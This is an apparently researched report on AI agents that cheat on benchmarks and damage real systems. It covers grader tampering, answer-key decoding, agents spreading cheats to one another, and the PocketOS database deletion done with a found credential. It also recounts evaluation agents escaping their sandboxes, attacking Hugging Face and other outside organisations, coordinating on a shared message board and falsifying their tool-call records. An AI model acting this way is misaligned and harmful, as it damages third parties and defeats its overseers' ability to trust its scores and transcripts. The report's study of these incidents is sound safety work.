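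HackDetect also makes mistakes. In a test on 53 hand-labeled Frontier Science runs, it correctly flagged 29 of the 38 runs that had copied a source, missed the other 9, and wrongly flagged 2 more, so the 67% may be too low.

The audit also measures how much a shortcut adds to a score:

score inflation = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

In the five cases with a usable comparison, the inflation ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 1.00 came from an empty submission that received full credit, so the agent needed no strategy to get it. The 0.447 came from Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. Agents that found the paper may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the shortcut may not explain the whole gap. These are also only five selected cases, so they can't show how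 large the inflation typically is.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites another audit of SWE-bench Pro, in which the coding company Cursor reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8. Cursor's auditing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known fix. HackDetect flagged only 10.8% of the SWE-bench Pro runs it examined, even though those were preselected as suspicious. The audits used different judges and samples, and the agents may have had different access to the web, so neither percentage is a fixed property of the benchmark.

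### Shortcuts that the agent can ignore

A locked grader does not help when the shortcut is in the data. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) has agents build predictors from synthetic tables, with a public test set they can use to improve their scores. Each table contains a planted shortcut that works on the public test set but fails on a hidden one.

In one task, the same users or devices appear in both the training data and the public test, so the agent can look up their past values instead of predicting new ones. In another, the public test contains near-copies of training rows. In the remaining task, the labels are random, so an honest agent should get about 50% right and report that there is nothing to learn.

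Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents 180 times each. Two language models judged the runs and classified 57.1% of them as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. Across all agents, the rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated users and 16.3% on the coin flips. In half of the runs, the prompt included an extra rule that warned against these shortcuts. The rule lowered the average rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, which accounted for most of the drop, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

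The runs without the extra rule are hard to interpret as cheating, because their prompt set low error on the public test as the goal. A company that expects the same customers to return would normally use their histories, and nothing in the prompt warned that the hidden test would contain only new customers. The 54.0% is better evidence, since those agents had a rule to break. But it is not a rate of deliberate cheating, because the judges were also told to count ordinary tuning that improved the public score and failed on the hidden data.

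For six of the seven agents, another judge found signs that the agent had noticed the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both original judges had called hacking. But an agent can notice a shortcut without recognizing that it is illegitimate. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its hacking runs and questioned it in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% of its hacking runs and submitted the result anyway.

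### More than 100 cheating solutions

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found cheating in its own capability tests. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, its staff identified more than 100 solutions as cheating, and there were probably further attempts that failed. This count doesn't show how often models cheat, and the rate varies widely by task. Rogero reports that on an early version of the MirrorCode tasks, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

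In June 2026 cheating left METR without a usable measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR normally estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Its estimate depended on how it treated those runs:

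| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

None of these treatments shows how well the model performs without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task properly. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement, and relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

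### Cheating that spreads between agents

Developers increasingly run agents in teams that read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether one agent's cheating affects the others, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to stop and report if it could not complete the task.

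Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of this difference to a sentence in the team instructions that stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without it.

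When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it already had.

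Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, with one planted cheater in each. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The model itself does not change, and these results suggest that the effect depends mostly on what is in an agent's context.

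About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Something similar happened in a group of 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. 14% cheated despite instructions not to, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The role of imitation is less clear in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents under test. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that those agents would probably not have found the message board they shared unless they were already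 looking for ways to cheat.

### Models that recognize a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters most for safety tests, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave and count how often it does. A support agent that recognizes that a shop is fake might check every refund carefully there and be less careful with real customers. The test would then make the agent look safer than it is. A test could also make an agent look less safe than it is, if the agent concludes that no real money is involved and takes risks it would otherwise avoid.

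In the clearest recent example, which Anthropic reported in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that its question came from BrowseComp, a capability benchmark of difficult web searches, and then tried to find and decode the answer key. Rogero counts two successful attempts and sixteen failures. Recognizing the test clearly changed what the model did in those runs, but it led the model to seek a higher capability score, which tells us little about whether models hide bad behavior in safety tests.

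METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. METR found the model's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it and would probably detect worse tendencies too. METR would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because it might have learned to avoid detection. By that reasoning, a good safety score could mean that a model behaves well or that it hides its misbehavior, and METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell which.

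Neither example includes a controlled comparison, in which the same model does the same task with and without signs of a test. A model can mention a test in its reasoning without changing its behavior, or recognize one without mentioning it. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports a related criticism from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that many tests for secret misbehavior rely on anecdotes and lack hypotheses and control conditions. Evaluation awareness plausibly distorts safety scores, but these cases do not show by how much.

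### Bad tasks or a disposition to cheat

People who study reward hacking disagree about whether it is mainly a symptom of badly built tests or a disposition that a model carries into real work.

Several results support blaming the tests, and an agent that cheats when told only to maximize a number has arguably followed its instructions. Locked graders and repaired benchmarks remove many opportunities to cheat, and the rates in the audit by Shao and colleagues vary enormously between benchmarks. Wording also affects how often agents cheat. In addition to testing the sentence about acceptance, Vaid found that a note admitting the test was faulty cut copying by GPT-4.1 from 86% to 44%. In a small preliminary experiment, Prasad and colleagues removed the rules against specific kinds of cheating from PostTrainBench, in which agents train a small language model. Agents cheated in four of five runs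 without the rules and in none of four with them.

Models behave very differently on the same task, which bad tests cannot explain. After one accepted cheat, 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Clear rules don't reliably prevent cheating. AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations, often without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that these tasks had explicit rules and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI asked afterwards, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time.

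Training experiments offer more direct evidence of a disposition. Anthropic found that a model that learned to reward hack during training also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, report some of the same effect outside a company's production training. However, Anthropic reduced the effect by telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed. So what a model learns from cheating depends partly on whether its instructions forbid it, which gives both sides some support.

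The evidence from real work is thinner. Rogero cites a study of real coding sessions by the research organization Transluce, which found that agents often overstated their success or weakened reviews. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained severe cases. METR cataloged 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 24 come from public documents, and METR believes that most of those 24 happened in real use. But 21 of the 24 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, so the catalog mostly reflects which companies publish such cases. Neither source compares how often the same model cheats in tests and in similar real work, which would be needed to settle the dispute.

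The answer affects how far the shop can trust a good test result. If cheating is a disposition, an agent that gets around a faulty test might also look for a way around a refund limit. A locked grader would give the shop an accurate score for the agent's ability but could hide this tendency, because failed attempts at tampering don't change the score. The shop would also have to record the attempts, as Atinafu and Cohen did by logging changes to the agent's copy of the grading script even when those changes could not affect the result.

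## How a tool call changes a real system

An agent that edits its own copy of a locked grading script changes nothing outside the test, but when the same agent calls a live refund tool, it changes a customer's bank balance. The shop's chance of reversing that change depends on how far the call has progressed.

### From proposal to effect

The $400 refund goes through six steps:

1. The model proposes the refund by writing a tool call for 40000 cents.
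2. The harness parses the call. It confirms that the text is well formed and finds the function in its own code that handles refunds.
3. The harness attaches the shop's key and sends the request to Stripe.
4. Stripe accepts the request after verifying the key and confirming that the refund does not exceed the original charge.
5. Stripe commits the change, which means that it records the refund and starts to pay it.
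6. Other systems react. The customer's bank, for example, credits the card.

Code at any of the first four steps can stop the refund and leave nothing to repair, because no money has moved yet. After step 5, recovery depends on what the service has kept. Some services hide deleted data and erase it later (a *soft delete*), so they can restore it in the meantime, while others erase it immediately. After step 6, correcting the record no longer restores the original situation, because the customer may already have spent the money.

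A service's designers decide how long a committed change stays recoverable, and they can set different rules for two routes to the same action. Until late April 2026, customers of the hosting company Railway who deleted a storage volume from the website's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. A deletion through the API ran immediately and customers could not undo it, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's own account of an incident that month. The API request contained only the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier, neither of which showed whether the customer could undo the deletion.

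### API calls, code edits and found credentials

An agent can also change a system by editing files, and it may come across credentials that nobody meant it to use.

| | Reach | Speed | Reversibility | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **API call with the supplied credential** | Everything in the credential's scope | Usually seconds | Depends on the service | The service can log the call under the agent's credential |
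| **Code edit** | Files on one machine at first, then everyone who uses the released software | Slow if a person reviews it, immediate if the agent runs the code itself | Easy if an earlier version exists elsewhere, but effects of code that has already run remain | A reviewer can compare the old and new versions line by line |
| **API call with a found credential** | Everything in that credential's scope, which its owner may not know | Usually seconds | Depends on the service | The call looks like the credential owner's normal traffic |

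A list of permitted tools can be misleading if the agent can find a credential. If one of the agent's tools runs commands and the agent can read a file containing a service's key, it can send the service its own request with that key. The request then bypasses the harness's refund function and any check on amounts in that function.

Developers usually keep earlier versions of their code and review changes before release. This makes code edits safer only if the review happens before the code runs. When an agent writes a script and runs it a moment later, the edit can do damage as quickly as an API call.

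### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, later confirmed the deletion request and the type of credential used. Crane's account is the only source for what the agent was doing beforehand.

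According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a key that would allow the deletion and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single deletion request with `curl`, a program for making web requests. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

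Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it gave access to everything in the account. He wrote in his post that every Railway token had this full access and that Railway gave no warning. Abdelwahab disputes that every token had full access but largely concedes the lack of warning. Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but its setup process did not make the choice obvious, and the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

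However, a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab does not describe any token limited to one kind of operation, apart from the permissions that users grant to third-party apps. A token for managing the live site's domains would presumably have needed access to the production environment, which also contained the database.

Once the agent had the token, no further check blocked the deletion. Abdelwahab describes the API as "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs", where a mutation is a request that changes data. Crane reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that the deletion should not have been possible and that the company had evals for this. The evals Abdelwahab describes test Railway's own agent, which holds destructive changes for the user to review. If Cooper meant those, even a perfect score would have been no evidence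 about what another company's agent could do through the API.

PocketOS had also given the agent written rules. When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user requests them. Such commands can erase a project's version history. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule's purpose covers it but its wording does not. The agent's answer is weak evidence of why it acted, because the model wrote it afterward in reply to a question, although Crane treats it as a confession. The deletion request is much better evidence of what the agent did.

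The backups seemed to have disappeared with the database. Railway let customers schedule daily, weekly and monthly backups and kept the monthly ones for 89 days, according to Railway's *Backups*. But Crane quotes a warning elsewhere in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. The newest copy PocketOS could recover by itself was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct the bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and emails.

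Railway restored the data on Sunday. In ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), Crane and Cooper both say this took about 30 minutes once Cooper stepped in. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable, but that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case a data center fails. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained, but Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. The reported gap probably comes from Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery.

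Customers could not have counted on such a recovery. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had lost a volume and asked for help in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Later, in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had accidentally deleted data inside a database asked for the same help that PocketOS had received. Someone replied that the case was very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway keeps safeguards for that. Railway has since extended the dashboard's 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

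Some retellings get the credential or the companies wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, but Crane and Railway agree that the credential was a Railway token. This mistake matters because it would direct readers to the wrong company's permission settings. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, which only supplied the model.

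### Live data mistaken for disposable data

The PocketOS agent wrote to Crane that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. Other developers have lost live data through similar confusion. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, destroyed a website's live network, services and database while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using it to update the site. The database held years of course data. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation had treated the live system as safe to delete. AWS support staff helped Grigorev restore the data.

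*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes a July 2026 case based on one developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and fix problems on its own. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the database management tool Prisma that compares versions of a database's structure.

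One option of that command takes the address of a *shadow database*, a disposable database that Prisma empties and rebuilds for the comparison. The agent entered the address of the live database. Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and other content. Two tables no longer existed afterward because Prisma rebuilt the database from outdated instructions that did not include them. The developer could recover most of the data from backups and other sources, but still had to rebuild the site.

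The command's name makes it sound like a harmless comparison. A filter that looked for words such as "delete" or "drop" would probably have let it through, and a person approving it would have needed to know what the shadow option does. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, Madden (2026) argues that database deletions by agents are really failures of tools. Prisma has a commercial interest in this view, since the post promotes a new version meant to prevent such failures. An earlier version already refused the most destructive commands from agents it detected until a person consented. Madden's argument fits this case only partly, because the developer had also given the agent full access to the live data.

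In another case, from September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post is no longer online, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, found no independent confirmation of the loss.

The project analyzed historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to make and test repairs in a copy, the mirror, and to leave the originals alone. Ten tasks went well. In the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild the mirror. It found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but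 lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there.

The script's log lists 55,550 deletions, including 7,332 files that belonged to the mirror. The developer takes the remaining 48,218 to be live files. The script deleted about 540 files a second, too fast for anyone to read the log and intervene in time. The agent reported the damage only after the script had finished.

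The script also damaged the folder that held the project's version history, which would normally have made the files easy to restore. The developer had no up-to-date copy anywhere else. InternetUA reports that thousands of file names survived in the history without the files' contents.

Testing a safeguard can cause the loss it is meant to prevent. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reported that a developer lost real files during such a test.

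### Expected loss

A simple model combines the chance of a mistake with the damage it does:

expected loss per action = P(wrong action) × P(no check stops it) × damage that cannot be undone

The second probability is the share of wrong actions that the check misses. The damage includes both the cost of recovery and any permanent loss. As before, the live shop's agent handles 1,000 refunds a month, gets 2% of them wrong and overpays by $360 on each wrong one. These figures and the others below are invented for illustration.

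| Shop's arrangements | Wrong refunds | Not stopped | Lasting damage | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check, and no customer returns the money | 2% | 100% | $360 | $7,200 |
| A check that misses one wrong refund in ten | 2% | 10% | $360 | $720 |
| The same check, and half the customers return the excess | 2% | 10% | $180 on average | $360 |

The model covers one kind of wrong action at a time, so the shop has to add up the losses from every kind. Rare mistakes can make up most of the total. Suppose the agent can run scripts with the company key, and that on one ticket in 10,000 it mistakenly refunds 1,000 orders of $400 each. With no check and no recovery, this adds an expected loss of $40 per ticket, or $40,000 a month, more than five times the loss from ordinary errors. There is about a 95% chance that the mistake would never occur in a test of 500 tickets (0.9999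 to the power 500). The shop could therefore estimate the 2% error rate well and still know almost nothing about its largest expected loss.

Wrong scores also distort the estimate. The grader that ignores amounts finds no wrong refunds, so the first factor is zero and the expected loss is $0, whatever the other two factors are. The check's measured miss rate can also be too low. If the check takes the agreed amount from the agent's summary of the ticket, an agent that misreads the ticket also gives the check the wrong figure. The check may miss one wrong refund in ten in tests with correct summaries, but nearly all the wrong refunds that result from a misread ticket.

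In the PocketOS case, the token allowed the deletion without any further check, so the second factor was 1. Estimates of the third factor changed over the weekend. On Saturday, Crane believed that three months of bookings were gone. After Railway restored the data, the lasting damage was the outage and the work of reconstructing bookings by hand.

### Counting incidents

Using the model outside an invented shop requires an estimate of how often agents take harmful actions. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) has the largest available count. It searched X for transcripts of conversations and command-line sessions with AI systems, and identified 698 incidents in more than 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026.

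They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what a system's developers or users intend. But the 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a broader category that can include a single unwanted action with no concealment. An agent that deletes the wrong files and immediately admits it could qualify, and so can one that lies to a user without damaging any system. The 698 is therefore not a count of scheming or of damaged systems.

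The search covered only posts that matched certain keywords and contained an image or a link to a shared chat. Shaffer Shane and colleagues scored the reports on a nine-point scale, kept those with at least five points and merged duplicates. Because there were so many transcripts and so few incidents, even a small error rate could account for a large share of the incidents. If this process wrongly accepted 0.2% of the transcripts that showed no incident, and none of these were duplicates, about 366 of the 698 incidents would be false. Screenshots are also easier to fake than links to shared chats.

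Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives about 0.4%, but this is not the rate at which agents misbehave. The collection includes only transcripts that somebody posted, and people rarely post sessions in which an agent simply did its job. Many incidents are also missing because users did not notice them, kept them private or described them without a screenshot. The researchers' choice of keywords also affects the fraction, so the true rate could be much lower or higher.

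Selection can also create a trend. Suppose agents cause 1,000 incidents every month, and users post 2% of them in October but 10% in March, after a few such posts have become popular. The count rises from 20 to 100 although the agents behave no worse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found a similar increase, 4.9-fold between the first month and the last. Posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold over the same period, so growing interest in the subject probably does not explain the whole increase. People may also have been running more agents. If they ran about three times as many in March as in October, that would account for the remaining factor of about 2.9, and the rate per run may not have changed. The increase is statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but selection is still possible.

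Databases built from news reports have a different bias. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that these databases favor novel or emotional stories and those with large, measurable harm. The PocketOS deletion was such a story, and Leib reports that Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page groups three reports of the deletion into one incident, so it is counted once. The loss of a customer's volume on 13 April appeared only in a support thread, so a count based on news would probably miss it.

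Entries can also be out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organization's incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" and does not mention the recovery. Anyone using such entries to estimate lasting damage would overestimate the PocketOS loss.

Fast, complete and obvious failures are the easiest to notice and share. In the PocketOS deletion, the July database reset and the loss of 48,218 files, the agent also admitted fault, which made the cases easy to quote. A support agent that refunds $36 too much every few days leaves nothing dramatic to share. The published cases are good evidence that particular failures can happen and how, but they do not provide the first factor in the expected-loss model.

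Estimating that factor requires knowing how many actions agents took, including those that went well. Hosting companies are well placed to collect this data for deletions. Railway, for example, could calculate the share of API deletions that customers reverse during its 48-hour delay. This would miss mistakes that nobody notices within two days, and Railway would have to separate agents' requests from those of ordinary scripts, which may use the same tokens.

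## Evaluations that acted on real systems

The agents that deleted PocketOS's database and the 48,218 files were doing ordinary work for their users. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies and a government institute disclosed that agents had attacked real organizations while taking tests of hacking skill. Most of the tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice computer and bring back a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. In every case the testers wanted the agents to attack only practice systems.

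The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Several other cases happened in practice networks built by Irregular, which makes cybersecurity tests for AI developers. Britain's AISI had another in its own tests.

| Test | Instructions | Access | Authorized targets | Real systems affected | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's ExploitGym runs** | Exploit one specified flaw in a program; any other route counts as a failure | No internet, but an internal service for installing software | The practice program | Hugging Face's servers, credentials and private code; parts of OpenAI's research network | No gain |
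| **Anthropic's tests with Irregular** | Capture a flag in a simulation with "no internet access" | Open internet, by mistake | The fictional targets, though no prompt listed them as the limit | Systems and data of several outside organizations | No reported gain |
| **OpenAI's test with Irregular** | Find hidden information in a simulation without internet access | Open internet, by mistake | The simulated network | One real website and its data | None reported |
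| **AISI's tests** | Break into three simulated networks; some systems are out of bounds | Open internet, on purpose | The simulated networks | An open-source project, its maintainer and accounts on outside services | None reported; the most serious attempts failed |

### Why testers remove the safeguards

Developers release their strongest models with *classifiers*, separate programs that read what goes into and out of the model and block dangerous requests. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident says that the company runs ExploitGym without classifiers to estimate the most a model can do, then uses the result to choose safeguards for the released version. With the classifiers on, a low score could mean that the model cannot hack or that a classifier stopped it. The difference matters because an attacker could steal the model or find a way past the classifier.

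Leaving the classifiers on would also end most of these tests before they began. Anthropic found that the classifiers for its model Fable 5 reacted to the instructions alone, within the first 7,000 tokens. Removing the classifiers is common practice. Joshua Saxe, co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that what OpenAI did was "totally normal."

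In the expected-loss model, removing the safeguards raises both the chance of a wrong action and the chance that no check stops it. Testing makes a wrong action more likely still, because evaluators tell the model to attack something, reward persistence and may run the test thousands of times. Only containment then protects outsiders, so a test without safeguards needs better containment than a released product does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment.

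### OpenAI and Hugging Face

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, each built around a known software flaw. OpenAI started a large set of runs in early July and intended every agent to work alone and offline. The agents could reach one internal service, which they needed to install software and which had its own internet connection. They found previously unknown flaws in that service, then used it to get online and leave messages for one another.

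Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own tests on 20 July. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

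Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve honestly. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Those tasks are 22% of the benchmark, but they made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Difficulty may not explain all of this, since agents on hard tasks also run longer and have more time to find a message board.

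*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites a higher estimate of impossible tasks, with 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's programs not exploitable through the specified flaw. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. If the estimate holds for OpenAI's 898 tasks, about 270 to 360 were impossible to solve as intended, but only 198 had never yielded a correct flag. In that case, models found the flag for at least 70 impossible tasks by some unintended route.

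OpenAI's grader would have passed those runs because it checked only the flag, but the agents did not know this. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. They had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended flaw. They expected to fail that check, so they looked for a way to fool it. Some kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the correct flag, and the intrusion did not improve their scores.

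OpenAI and the outside investigators explain the incident somewhat differently. OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, since many had already ruled out a legitimate solution to their tasks. If OpenAI is right, hiding the answers better would remove much of the incentive, but Wijk and colleagues' explanation suggests that removing impossible tasks would do more.

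About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realized the attack was unethical and outside their task. Some refused to take part. One had doubts and paused, but continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Benchmark scores normally treat each run as a separate trial, but these agents shared information and coordinated across runs.

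The agents also falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the investigators examined (about 7%), so the record shows a different command or result from the real one. All the examples they found were small trials, but they show that some of these agents could rewrite their own trajectories, which graders and investigators who rely on trajectories assume is impossible.

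The investigation lasted only six days at OpenAI's offices, covered a period that OpenAI chose, and did not examine how the behavior arose in training. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. Their account of who posted on the board is the strongest part, because they traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them and estimate that their transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. Their account of the agents' goals is weaker because it relies more on GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries.

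After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the public ChatGPT product's harness and system prompt. This is good evidence that the model behaved far worse in the research set-up than it would for customers. It also means that a reassuring test of the public product would have been weak evidence about how the agents running inside the company behaved.

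A hundredfold reduction may still be too small when many agents run at once. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a 1% chance of starting an attack, and the production harness cuts this to 0.01%. If the agents act independently, the chance that at least one starts an attack is still about 86% (1 − 0.9999^20,000). These figures are invented, but in July a few agents' discoveries drew in hundreds of others.

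### Four incidents in an "offline" environment

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in six runs. Anthropic later found a fourth case, which brought the total to seven runs. In all seven runs, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

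Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the seven runs. It failed to get the flag from its fictional target, then found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. It took credentials and user data, and in one run it deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that inspect new packages. One company exposed its credentials in the process, and the model used them to enter the company's database.

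The other two incidents began when the practice machine became unavailable. An internal research model was still working when its practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It searched for the machine elsewhere and broke into an outside company's system, then stopped when it identified the company as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice machine unreachable. It determined that the task was impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. It tried to stop seven more times. By the end of the run, it had entered a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

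A score of zero on either task would misrepresent the model's skill, because the target was gone. The missing target also put outsiders at risk. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a new instruction that let it end a broken task without penalty, and the model quit every time within four turns of losing the target. Having that option in the original run would have given Anthropic a more accurate result and probably kept the model away from the real company.

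### How the first search missed a case

For the July report, Anthropic needed to find every run in which a model might have reached the internet. It used an AI agent to search for them quickly, then scanned 141,006 runs. The search left out a set of transcripts that also had internet access, which nobody noticed until August, when staff were assembling transcripts for METR to review. The scan could not have found the fourth incident, from January, because it was in the omitted set. The large number of runs scanned had made the review look more thorough than it was.

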